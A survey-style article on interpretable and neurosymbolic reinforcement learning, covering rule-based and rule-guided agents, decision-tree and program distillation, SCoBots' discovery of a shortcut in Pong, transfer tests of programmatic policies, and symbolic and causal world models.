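In the ordinary games, most of the improvement over PQN was already present before the rules were added. The neural version accounts for 740 of the 868 points that the symbolic version gained over PQN in Seaquest, and for 4.4 of the 7.6 extra divers. In Kangaroo, it accounts for 23 of the 37 percentage points of extra progress, and it scored higher than the symbolic version. Scores varied greatly between the six training runs, particularly in Kangaroo, where the neural version's score of 1,889 has a standard deviation of 1,771.

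Rules mattered much more in Seaquest without enemies. PQN and the neural version both scored 0, while the symbolic version scored 9,417 and the mixed version 2,483. With nothing to shoot, the agent has to rescue divers to earn points. The symbolic rules start a rescue whenever a diver is available and the submarine doesn't need to surface. The mixed version can still choose to fight, which probably explains why it gained less. In Kangaroo, the symbolic version lost more progress than the neural one when the threats disappeared, so rules do not guarantee this kind of robustness.

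The rules also contain knowledge from the manual. Researchers could separate the value of that knowledge from the value of writing it as rules by training a neural meta-policy to imitate the rules and then removing the enemies. Emunds and colleagues did not try this, but they gave PQN the same knowledge in another form, using the symbolic rules to select which skill's reward it received at each moment. PQN did far worse than NEXUS, learning some behaviours well but failing to coordinate them. Separate networks for separate skills therefore seem to matter as much as the knowledge does.

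GPT-4o's contribution needed substantial editing. For Seaquest, the researchers cut its four skills to three, changed all the remaining rewards, set the distance and oxygen thresholds, and reordered the rules. One of its functions calculated rescued divers as six minus the number on the screen, which would count divers as rescued before they had appeared. The researchers replaced it with the game's own count. They wrote the Crafter rewards and the mixed version's rules by hand.

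### Rules that only guide training

Rules can also help a neural network learn even if they don't control the finished agent. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026) tested this on DoorKey, a grid where the agent must find the key that matches a door, unlock it and reach a goal. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, so an untrained agent can wander for a long time without learning anything. The rules came from an earlier study with a 5 × 5 grid and one key. One recommends picking up a key if it matches the door's colour and the agent's hands are empty.

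A DQN normally explores by choosing a random action with probability ε, which falls during training. The new method weights this random choice, giving a recommended action weight ρ and every other action weight 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.8 and one recommended action out of five, the agent chooses the recommended action in half of its exploratory steps instead of a fifth.

The rules also influence how the agent chooses actions from its Q-values. The program multiplies each value by 1 + εw, where w is the action's weight. If ε is 0.3, a recommended action's value can rise from 0.50 to 0.62 while another's rises from 0.55 to 0.58, so the agent follows the recommendation. This assumes that Q-values are positive. In a task with penalties, a recommended action could have a negative value, which the multiplication would lower further.

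On an 8 × 8 grid with four keys, the method earned more than twice the return of a plain DQN. On 16 × 16 grids, it was the only method with an acceptable return when there were one or two keys, but it did as badly as the others with four. Veronese and colleagues found that reasoning with the rules added only about 1% to 5% to training time. Trusting the rules completely made results worse, as did setting ρ to 0.5 or less. At 0.5, the agent gives recommended and other actions equal weight, and below 0.5 it favours actions that the rules don't recommend.

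In DoorKey, ε never fell below 0.3, so the rules still influenced choices at the end of training. The training results therefore do not show how well the network would play alone.

Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, adapted the idea to PPO and let the rules' influence fade to zero. One version, H-PPO-Product, multiplies the weight of recommended actions by up to two before rescaling, which can raise an action's probability from 0.2 to 0.33. H-PPO-Product was the only method to get close to the best possible return on a 16 × 16 DoorKey grid with four keys.

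The other version, H-PPO-SymLoss, adds a term to the training objective and doesn't change how actions are chosen. PPO normally limits how far one update can move a policy from its previous version. The extra term applies the same kind of limit relative to a reference policy that favours recommended actions. If the reference policy gives a recommended action a probability of 0.5 and another action 0.125, the term encourages the recommended action up to a probability of 0.6 when it works well, but the other only up to 0.15.

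This helped in the office task with coffee and mail, even though the rules covered only the coffee. SymLoss learned slowly but ended with the highest return, while Product levelled off just above 0.65. The order reversed in WaterWorld, where the agent has to touch moving balls in a set order of colours. With two colour sequences to complete and rules for only one, Product reached almost 0.6, while SymLoss did worse than plain PPO. Murari and colleagues suggest that the extra term can restrict exploration too early. It can strengthen successful behaviour that the agent has already found, but it does little to help the agent find such behaviour.

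### A readable actor with a neural critic

*Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds the actor from rules but keeps a neural critic, because an actor-critic agent needs its critic only during training.

Each action has its own list of weighted rules, such as "if velocity is below 4 and position is above 8, add 0.32". The actor adds up the weights of the rules that apply and converts the totals into probabilities. Unlike NUDGE, the method does not need a trained neural agent to suggest candidate rules. It searches for new conditions during training, gives priority to rules that add to what the existing ones cover, and removes the rules with the lowest weights.

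Yang and colleagues report that the method matches or exceeds representative neural and symbolic methods in seven environments. The scores below come from a machine-written summary on the website Papernotes, so they are less certain than figures from the paper itself. Higher scores are better in every row, and the last two rows cover heating and ventilation control in buildings.

| Environment | Rule actor | PPO | Best other method listed |
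|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 499 | 499 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −132 | −150 | −135 |
| Acrobot | −88 | −83 | −80 |
| Blackjack | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Postman | 27 | 34 | 35 |
| Building, one zone | −1.25 million | −1.87 million | −1.33 million |
| Building, five zones | −1.46 million | −1.68 million | −1.59 million |

The rule actor led in three environments and clearly trailed in Postman. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 12 rules per action worked best. Fewer than ten left some situations uncovered, and too many caused overfitting.

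These rules are propositional. They compare individual measurements with thresholds and have no variables that stand for objects, so they have no built-in way to handle an extra object. The method is evidence that readable policies can perform well on small control tasks, but not that they transfer.

### What stays readable when a network chooses

The rule actor's policy is completely visible, though predicting a move in CartPole can still mean checking 24 rules and adding up their weights. When rules only guide training, people cannot read the policy itself. Veronese and colleagues say their method enhances interpretability, but people can read only the advice the network received, and the network may have learned not to use it.

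In BlendRL, people can read the logic policy and the rules for switching between it and the neural network. In Seaquest, the rule that favours the logic policy when the submarine is full of divers has a weight of 1.0, but the one for low oxygen has a weight of only 0.02, so training almost switched off a rule that sounds essential. When the network is in control, its decisions are explained by a map of influential pixels. Shindo and colleagues describe these maps as noisy, although they tend to highlight relevant objects. The logic policy still gives a clear explanation at these moments, but it may leave out what the agent is reacting to, such as a monkey.

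Although the rules are readable, what they mean depends on the code behind their predicates. In the appendix to *BlendRL*, the function for `close_by` returns a higher value the farther away an object is. This may be a misprint, since the agents played well, but someone who read only the rules could not notice it.

The rules in the mixed version of NEXUS determine less of the agent's behavior than they appear to. In Seaquest, the agent rescued divers in only 30% of the steps where rescuing was allowed, and surfaced in 70% of the steps where surfacing was allowed. Since fighting is always allowed, the rules don't guarantee that the submarine will surface when its oxygen runs low. Replacing the learned choice among allowed skills with a random one clearly reduced performance, so much of the agent's competence comes from that learned choice, which people cannot read.

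The symbolic version guarantees which skill is active, but not what that skill does. Emunds and colleagues therefore claim only to explain why the agent selects a skill and what the skill was trained to achieve. Even a skill's name can mislead. The fighting skill is rewarded for any increase in score, and in Seaquest the score also rises when the submarine brings divers to the surface, so a network labeled "fight enemies" would be rewarded for doing that too.

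## Policies turned into decision trees and programs

Most of the readable policies so far relied on people to supply candidate rules or a strategy. With distillation, researchers instead fit a decision tree or short program to a neural network that already plays well, then use the tree or program in place of the network. This is attractive because the readable policy only has to imitate a network that has already done the difficult learning by trial and error.

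A *decision tree* is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. In Pong, the first question might be whether the ball is higher than the agent's paddle. Every path ends in an action, so a person can trace any decision by following a single path.

### Learning from the student's own mistakes

The simplest way to distil a network into a decision tree is to record its play and fit the tree to the recorded states and actions, but small copying errors can grow. For example, a network that drives well stays near the middle of the road, so the recording contains few examples of a car at the edge. If the tree steers slightly wrong and the car drifts outwards, the tree was fitted to little data on how to recover, and its next action may take the car further off course.

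DAgger (dataset aggregation) instead collects its data while the student tree plays, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains. The network labels each state the tree visits with the action it would have taken there. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new tree and repeats. After a few rounds, the data include the tree's typical mistakes and the actions the network would take to recover from them. This works only if the network chooses good actions in states that it would rarely reach by itself.

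DAgger counts every disagreement between tree and network equally, although some matter far more than others. VIPER, which *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced, gives more weight to the states where a mistake could be expensive. *MAVIPER* (2022), which adapts the method to several agents, states the weight as:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's estimate of the return from state s, and the minimum is the value of the worst action there. Suppose the ball in Pong has just left the agent's paddle, and the value of moving up is 0.90 and of moving down 0.88. The weight is 0.02, because the agent has plenty of time to correct a wrong move. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, and the values are 0.90 and −0.70, the weight is 1.60. VIPER fits each tree to a weighted sample of the collected examples, so the second state is 80 times as likely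 to be drawn as the first.

These weights have a mathematical justification. The tree's expected return falls short of the network's by the sum, over the states the tree visits, of V(s) minus the value of the action the tree takes. The weight equals the loss from a mistake when there are two actions, but may overstate it when there are more, because the weight is based on the worst action.

Networks trained with methods such as PPO have no Q-function, so VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its Q-value. A state then gets a large weight if the network assigns some action a probability near zero. This weight reflects the network's confidence, which does not necessarily match how much the choice of action affects the return.

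VIPER fits each tree with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree from the top down, choosing at each point the question that best separates the examples. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. Its trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* reports that they do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

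Part of the problem is that CART picks each question for its immediate benefit and never revises it. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trains the tree directly by reinforcement learning instead of copying a network, so no performance is lost in copying. The tree makes hard yes-or-no choices when it plays, but training calculates updates as if those choices were smooth, so it can improve all the questions together.

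### SCoBots: trees that ask about relations

A decision tree that tests the brightness of individual pixels would be no easier to understand than a neural network. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) therefore pass everything the agent uses through concepts that people can name. They call their agents SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottlenecks Agents).

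In the experiments, a SCoBot receives OCAtari's list of objects, with each object's current and previous positions. Fixed functions then calculate relations between objects, such as their horizontal and vertical distances, and other quantities, such as an object's speed. A small neural network with two layers of 64 units learns to choose actions from these numbers, and the researchers then distil the network into a decision tree. In one Skiing scene, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance between the player and the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

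Each question in these trees concerns particular objects, such as the player and the left flag, whereas the logical rules of NUDGE and BlendRL use variables. A SCoBot's policy is therefore propositional, although its input is relational. The list of relations has a fixed length, and in crowded games designers can keep it short by including only the objects closest to the player, such as the nearest four in Freeway.

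Named concepts do make it easy for people to intervene. They can remove concepts they consider irrelevant before training, or use the concepts to write extra rewards. Delfosse and colleagues call the resulting agents guided SCoBots. These are the average scores in five of their nine games:

| Game | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Network playing from pixels | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
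| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as networks that play from pixels, but the pixel networks in their comparison were weak. When the researchers trained the same kind of network under older settings, which among other things limit the size of each reward, it scored 13,297 in Kangaroo instead of 790. The SCoBot scores come from the best versions saved during training, so they probably measure the small network rather than the tree distilled from it.

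The large gains from guidance in Skiing and Kangaroo came from extra rewards. Skiing normally gives the reward for passing between flags only at the end of a run, so agents struggle to learn which actions earned it. The researchers first added a reward based on distance to the flags, but the agent learned to stop between them, so they added another for speed. In Kangaroo, agents tend to stay on the bottom floor punching monkeys. Guided SCoBots completed the level after the researchers added a reward for progress towards the child. The pixel networks were trained without these extra rewards, so the results are stronger evidence for the value of better rewards than for that of readable policies.

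### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

In Pong, both kinds of agent seemed to do well without help, beating the computer-controlled opponent by a wide margin. Importance maps, which show the parts of the screen that influence a network's decision, highlighted the ball and both paddles for the pixel networks, as one would hope.

In the scene that Delfosse and colleagues examined, however, the SCoBot's tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. Across 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the two heights was 99.6%. An agent can therefore return the ball by lining up with the opponent's paddle. That paddle may even be the better guide, because the ball sometimes flickers on the screen.

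To check this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of both the SCoBots and the pixel networks fell to about the level of random play (−20.7 in ordinary Pong), although the change should hardly affect a player that watches the ball. The symbolic agent had learned the same shortcut as the neural ones, even though its input included the ball's position and the ball's distance from the agent's paddle.

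The importance maps were misleading, though not exactly wrong. A network that infers the ball's height from the opponent's paddle will be sensitive to that paddle, but the maps show only which objects affect a decision, not how the network uses them. The tree exposed the problem because it shows the relation behind each choice. It described only the SCoBot, however, so it was just a clue about the pixel networks until the altered game showed that they had the same weakness.

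An invisible opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which might confuse a pixel network for unrelated reasons. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used a change that avoids this problem. Their opponent stays visible but is "lazy", standing still while the ball approaches the agent, as in the earlier test of agents with object lists. They produced this by overwriting the opponent's position in the console's memory with its previous one. Every frame still looks like ordinary Pong, and the opponent is no harder to beat. These are the scores of six neural agents, none of which had trained on the altered game:

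| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA lost only three points, so a network that plays from pixels doesn't have to rely on the shortcut, although IMPALA was one of the weaker players to begin with. *JAXtari* (2026), a newer collection of modifiable Atari games, includes the lazy opponent and one that moves at random.

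Another group had suspected this shortcut three years before Delfosse and colleagues described it as previously unknown. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) trained agents on a purpose-built version of Pong. Agents whose opponent always tracked the ball did much better than agents whose opponent moved at random while the ball travelled away from it. The paper suggests that the better-performing agents used the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was, and would therefore generalise poorly. The SCoBot study added a readable policy that showed the shortcut, and a direct test of it.

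As a remedy, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the agent's list of objects and trained again. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play when the opponent was invisible. It learned to win with steep shots that the opponent had difficulty reaching. The researchers also mention a narrower correction, removing only the vertical distance between the two paddles, but their experiment did not use it. It might not have worked, since a network that still receives both paddles' positions can subtract one from the other.

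A second remedy left the opponent in place and changed the reward, penalising the agent in proportion to the vertical distance between its paddle and the ball. Agents trained this way did not depend on the opponent, and at the start of training they hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

Both remedies required someone to notice that a relation was suspicious and to know what the agent should have been watching. That is easy in Pong, which has only three moving objects. Neither remedy edited the tree, either. Delfosse and colleagues used it to diagnose the fault, then corrected the fault by retraining. (SCoBots did cope better than other agents with a larger set of altered games, losing about 20% of their score overall.)

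### Policies written as programs

A decision tree applies the same tests from scratch at every step. A *programmatic policy* is a short program in a restricted language that can also include arithmetic, loops or a memory of what the agent was doing. The language's designers decide which measurements a program can read, which operations it can use and how the parts may combine. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) describe the three main ways of finding such programs, then retest the claims that these programs transfer better than neural networks.

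Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), which Verma and colleagues introduced in 2018, writes programs for TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Its language builds on a standard engineering device, the PID controller. Such a controller adds three terms, based on the current error, the sum of recent errors, and how fast the measurement is changing. An example program uses this formula for the accelerator:

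acceleration = 3.97 × error + 0.01 × sum of recent errors + 48.79 × (previous reading − current reading)

The readings are engine speeds, and the error is the target speed minus the current reading. The target is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the centre of the track and 0.40 otherwise. Suppose the car is in the centre, the engine speed has just risen from 0.399 to 0.400, and the recent errors add up to 0.3. The three terms are 0.159, 0.003 and −0.049, so the acceleration is 0.113. The last term, which keeps the car from overshooting the target, is negative because the engine is already speeding up.

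To find such a program, NDPS first trains a neural driver and records its actions, using DAgger. It then generates many candidate programs by brute force and tunes the numbers in each to imitate the recorded actions. The candidate that drives best becomes the starting point for a local search for small changes that improve either the imitation or the driving. A successor called PROPEL also keeps the neural driver close to behaviour the language can express, so that a program can imitate it well. In the original experiments, NDPS programs completed tracks they had not trained on, while neural drivers crashed.

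Searching directly through programs is difficult because a small change to a program's text can completely change its behaviour. LEAPS, which Trivedi and colleagues introduced in 2021, searches through lists of numbers instead. It generates many random programs and trains a network to compress each one into a list of numbers and reconstruct the program from that list. The training also pushes programs that behave alike towards similar lists. For a new task, LEAPS decodes many lists into programs, runs them, and chooses its next lists near those whose programs earned the most reward.

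LEAPS programs control Karel, a simple robot on a grid. The language can test whether the cell in front, to the left or to the right is clear, and whether a marker lies on the current cell. A program can use these tests to guide the robot through a maze by following the wall on its right. If the right is clear, the robot turns right and moves. Otherwise it moves ahead if it can and turns left if it can't, repeating these steps until it finds a marker. The program doesn't refer to the grid's size, and Trivedi and colleagues reported that LEAPS programs generalised from small grids to grids of 100 × 100 cells better than neural networks did.

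*State-machine policies*, which Inala and colleagues introduced in 2020, are meant for repetitive behaviour. The policy is in one of a few modes, each with a fixed action, and simple conditions determine when it switches. To get out of a tight parking space, a car might drive forwards and left until it is within 0.30 of the car in front, then reverse to the right until it is close to the car behind, and repeat. Once it has cleared the car in front, the policy switches to a mode that straightens it out. A tighter space requires more repetitions but no new modes, so such a policy should transfer.

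A state machine also learns from a teacher, but this teacher is a search procedure rather than a neural network. It looks for action sequences that do well in particular situations while staying close to what the current state machine would do. The student groups the actions into modes and looks for conditions that explain the switches between them. The two steps then repeat.

### Testing the transfer claims again

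Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the earlier comparisons had confounded the form of the policy with other differences between the agents. They retrained the neural agents with a changed reward or input and tested them on the same kinds of unfamiliar task.

In TORCS, the neural drivers were faster than the programs on their training tracks, and Rajabpour and colleagues thought that this speed might be what made them crash elsewhere. The reward is:

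r = β · V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the car's distance from the centre line. Every term contains V, so the reward is the speed multiplied by β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|. Driving faster raises the reward when this factor is positive and lowers it when the factor is negative. Suppose the car points along the track and d is 0.6. With the original β of 1, the factor is 0.4, so driving faster raises the reward. If β is reduced to 0.5, the factor becomes −0.1, and the car gets a higher reward by slowing down.

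The researchers trained new neural drivers with β at 0.5. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, or the average distance at which the car crashed. The percentages show what share of the cautious drivers that had learned the training track also finished the new one.

| Track | NDPS program | Neural, β = 1 | Neural, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
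| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed at 1,608 m | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed at 1,902 m | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed at 1,688 m | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed at 3,232 m | 2:46 (100%) |

The original neural drivers therefore failed at least partly because of their reward. A neural network can transfer to new tracks, and on Ruudskogen the cautious neural drivers were over half a minute faster than the program.

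However, the percentages make the neural drivers look more dependable than they were. Only 13 of the 30 training runs on G-Track-1 and 4 of the 15 on Aalborg produced a driver that could finish the track it was trained on. About a third or fewer of all the runs produced a driver that could finish a given new track. NDPS succeeded in all three of its runs.

Caution also can't fully explain the programs' success. On G-Track-1, the NDPS program was 16 seconds faster than the cautious neural drivers, yet it transferred more reliably. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL would lose their advantage if these methods found faster programs for the training tracks, but that remains untested.

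In the Karel tasks, one of the original neural agents had received the whole grid as input. The researchers instead gave the new network only what a LEAPS program can test, namely whether the neighbouring cells are clear and whether there is a marker. This can be too little information. For example, the surroundings on a staircase can look the same whether the robot is going up or down. The researchers therefore added the robot's last action to the input as a minimal form of memory.

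The next table shows average returns, where 1 is the maximum. Each entry gives the return on the small training grids (8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells), followed by the return on 100 × 100 grids. The LSTM, a neural network with a learned memory, also takes only the nearby cells as input.

| Task | LEAPS program | Convolutional network, whole grid | LSTM, nearby cells | Plain network, nearby cells and last action |
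|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

Averaged over 30 training runs, the plain network matched or beat the LEAPS programs in every task on the large grids. Every method failed at that size on Harvester, in which the robot has to collect markers from all over the grid. The LSTM's failures show that the network has to be simple enough to learn a good policy from a limited view, in addition to having one.

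The plain network's success is less surprising given how few inputs it can receive. Four yes-or-no observations have 16 combinations, and five possible last actions bring the total to 80. Whatever the network learns therefore amounts to a table with 80 rows, which applies to a grid of any size. Much of the transfer that LEAPS appeared to get from its programs may have come from the human choice of what those programs could observe. This network is also not very opaque, because anyone could print the whole table.

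Rajabpour and colleagues give a similar explanation for why programs often transfer well. A program usually reads only a few measurements, whereas a network tends to use all its inputs, including cues that predict success only in training. The correction in Pong also worked by removing the misleading cue from the input.

Parking was harder for both kinds of policy. In training, the gap between the parked cars was between 12.0 and 13.5 units, and in the test it was between 11.0 and 12.0. The researchers trained 30 state machines and 15 DQNs, and tried each from 100 starting positions:

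| Measure | State machines | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Starts solved, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Starts solved, narrower gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Policies that solved every start, training gaps | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies that solved every start, narrower gaps | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

Which method is better depends on the measure. State machines had a smaller generalisation gap than DQN (10 percentage points compared with 68), but mainly because they did so badly in training. In the narrower spaces, DQN solved slightly more starts on average. But two state machines solved every test start and no DQN did, which matters to anyone who can train many policies and keep the best. Rajabpour and colleagues found no neural policy that transferred reliably in this task, and they consider it a better guide than the other two tasks to where programs might help.

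### Tasks that need a stack or a queue

Despite these results, Rajabpour and colleagues argue that programs may still have an advantage that the usual tests are too easy to reveal. They say fairer tests would require something that programs do readily and networks struggle to learn. Their main examples are storing information in a *stack*, which returns the most recently stored item first, or in a *queue*, which returns the oldest first.

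Their example is SparseMaze, a maze with wide corridors and few walls. In an ordinary Karel maze, the robot can follow a wall without remembering anything. In SparseMaze there may be no wall to follow, so a robot that sees only the neighbouring cells has to remember where it has been.

The neural agent was a network with a learned memory, trained with PPO. The program came from FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a Python program and versions that score well are kept. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on, using a queue to track which cell comes next. The program scored 1.00 on both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 grids. The neural agent scored 0.09 and 0.11, so it had not learned even the small mazes.

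This comparison is weak evidence for the advantage of programs because it has the same flaw that Rajabpour and colleagues found in earlier work. The winning program reads the positions of all the walls and the goal directly from the simulator, and the instructions to the language model explained how to do so. But the task, as described, allows the agent to sense only the cells around it. A fair test would give the network the full map as well, or restrict the program to the neighbouring cells.

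Breadth-first search appears in many textbooks and code collections, so the language model probably recalled it instead of working it out from the maze's rewards. The experiment still shows that a suitable program can work unchanged on a grid 25 times as large. But unlike the NDPS and LEAPS policies, which react to new observations at each step, this program plans a complete route before the robot moves, using a map and rules of movement that it did not have to learn.

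## Symbolic and causal world models

Unlike the SparseMaze program, an agent in an unfamiliar game has to learn the game's rules before it can plan with them. If it succeeds, it can replan when the goal or layout changes instead of relying on a policy fitted to the old one. How much this helps depends on whether the learned rules describe causes or only correlations.

### Relations, regularities and causes

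Suppose a switch opens a door and turns on a lamp above it. The switch is on in three-quarters of episodes. The agent sees the switch and the lamp, but not whether the door is open. Walking earns 1 if the door is open and −1 if it is closed, and waiting earns 0.

"The lamp is above the door" is a true relation, but it doesn't help the agent decide what to do. "The door is open whenever the lamp is on" is a regularity that predicts perfectly, and an agent that walks whenever the lamp is on earns the best possible average score, 0.75. But the lamp does not cause the door to open. Flipping the switch would open the door, while unscrewing the bulb would not affect it.

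Now suppose an electrician reverses only the lamp's wiring. The agent that follows the lamp then walks only when the door is closed, and its average score falls to −0.25. An agent that follows the switch still earns 0.75. The two policies scored the same before the change, and would have continued to do so however long they played in the original room.

Causal notation makes the difference explicit. Before the rewiring, P(open | lamp on) is 1, because seeing the lamp on shows that the switch is on. But P(open | do(lamp on)), the probability that the door is open if someone forces the lamp on, is only 0.75. A *causal Bayesian network* contains enough information to calculate both. It is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, plus the probability of each variable given its direct causes:

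P(switch, lamp, door) = P(switch) · P(lamp | switch) · P(door | switch)

To predict the effect of forcing the lamp on, one deletes the lamp's factor and keeps the others. Rewiring the lamp also changes only that factor, so an agent with such a model would need to correct only the lamp's factor.

A relational description does not specify which variables cause which. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) points out that symbolic reasoning about objects does not break up correlations like the one between the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) notes that generic object-centric models do not require their internal variables to form a causal graph.

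A method can use causal structure without representing objects or the relations between them. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025), for example, estimates which individual measurements influence the reward. It then creates extra training data by swapping the irrelevant measurements between recorded steps, so that the agent learns faster.

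### Learning rules and planning with them

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration of transfer through a learned model. The system represents a game as objects with true-or-false attributes. A *schema* is a rule that predicts one attribute at the next step from the agent's action and the attributes of nearby objects. For example, a schema might predict that a ball moving down with the paddle directly beneath it will be moving up at the next step. Other schemas predict rewards.

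The system chooses actions by reasoning backwards from a reward. In Breakout, the ball must hit a brick to earn the reward. To hit a brick, the ball must be moving up, so the paddle must be under it when it comes down. The system looks for actions that make these conditions true in the right order.

The schema network was trained on ordinary Breakout and then tested on variants of the game. One variant moved the paddle closer to the bricks, another put an unbreakable wall in front of them, and a third removed the bricks and launched three balls for the agent to keep in play. The schema network continued to play well without further training, while a neural actor-critic agent did much worse.

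These variants favour the method because they change the layout or the number of objects but not the physics. A rule about balls and paddles, for example, still holds with three balls. The designers also gave the system its objects as input and built in the assumption that only nearby objects affect each other. The result shows what accurate local rules can do when perception is already solved.

Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning from the Structure of the State Space*, reduced the human input further. Their method receives only a graph. Each node is a state with no description of its contents, and each arrow is a move labelled with its type, such as "pick up". For four blocks that can move between piles, the graph would have 73 nodes. The program searches for a set of objects, predicates and action rules that would generate exactly this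 graph, preferring small sets. A solver for logical constraints does most of the searching.

A single small example was enough to recover correct general rules for the blocks world, the Towers of Hanoi and Gripper. A standard planner can then use the rules with more objects or a different goal. However, the method needs the complete graph, in which a missing arrow means the move is impossible, and an agent exploring a large game will rarely have the complete graph. The method also numbers the predicates it finds rather than naming them, so a person still has to work out which one means `on`.

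*Theory-based* agents learn by trial and error instead. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) presents one called EMPA, which treats the rules of a game as a theory to test. EMPA tracks which possible rules, such as "touching a yellow object kills the player", fit its observations, and deliberately brings objects together when the outcome is uncertain. It then uses its current theory to simulate possible plans.

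On 90 simple video games, EMPA learned about as efficiently as people, within minutes of play, whereas deep reinforcement learning needed far more experience. EMPA also coped with new levels. But the games came from a description language with a limited set of object types and interactions, and EMPA's theories use much the same vocabulary, so it started with the possible rules and only had to learn which ones applied.

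### World models written as code

A general programming language removes this restriction but allows far too many programs to search blindly. Language models made the search practical by generating plausible programs from a few examples.

In *WorldCoder*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) have a language model write two Python functions, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward. If a prediction is wrong, the language model receives the counterexample and revises the code. The program must also satisfy an optimism condition. Until the agent has found a reward, the program must predict that some plan would earn one. When the agent follows that plan, it either earns the reward or observes something that shows the program is wrong.

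In tests on Sokoban, grid worlds with keys and doors, and simulated household tasks, WorldCoder needed far less experience than deep reinforcement learning. It transferred what it had learned to related environments by editing its code. A planner can use the finished program without consulting the language model before every move. The approach assumes that the state is given as a list of objects and that each action has a predictable result.

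One long program becomes hard to write and repair when many things happen at once. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) therefore combine many short programs in *PoE-World*. Each program, or expert, gives a probability for each possible next value of some property, and the system multiplies them:

P(next value) ∝ p₁(next value)^θ₁ · p₂(next value)^θ₂ · …

Training sets the weights θ, and an expert with a weight of 0 has no effect. Suppose an agent pushes the joystick right while standing against a wall. A joystick expert gives "moves right" a probability of 0.9 and "stays" 0.1, while a wall expert gives "moves right" 0.01 and "stays" 0.99. With both weights at 1, the products are 0.009 and 0.099, which normalize to a probability of about 0.92 for staying. Away from walls, the wall expert gives both outcomes 0.5, so the combined probability of moving right is 0.9.

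A new level can rearrange the walls without affecting either program. PoE-World used a small amount of play to learn models of Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards. A planner could use these models on levels that did not appear in that play. Its programs again worked on lists of objects instead of pixels.

Language models can also translate written rules into code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the rules of ten board and card games, with examples of play, and used a search algorithm to plan with the resulting code. In nine of the games, this method matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The result supports planning with explicit rules, but is weaker evidence about discovering them.

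Step-by-step planning still becomes slow over long tasks. TheoryCoder, a 2025 descendant of the theory-based agents, plans with general actions supplied by people, such as "move to", and uses learned Python code to work out the individual steps. Its successor, described in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), instead has a language model propose reusable general actions from experience.

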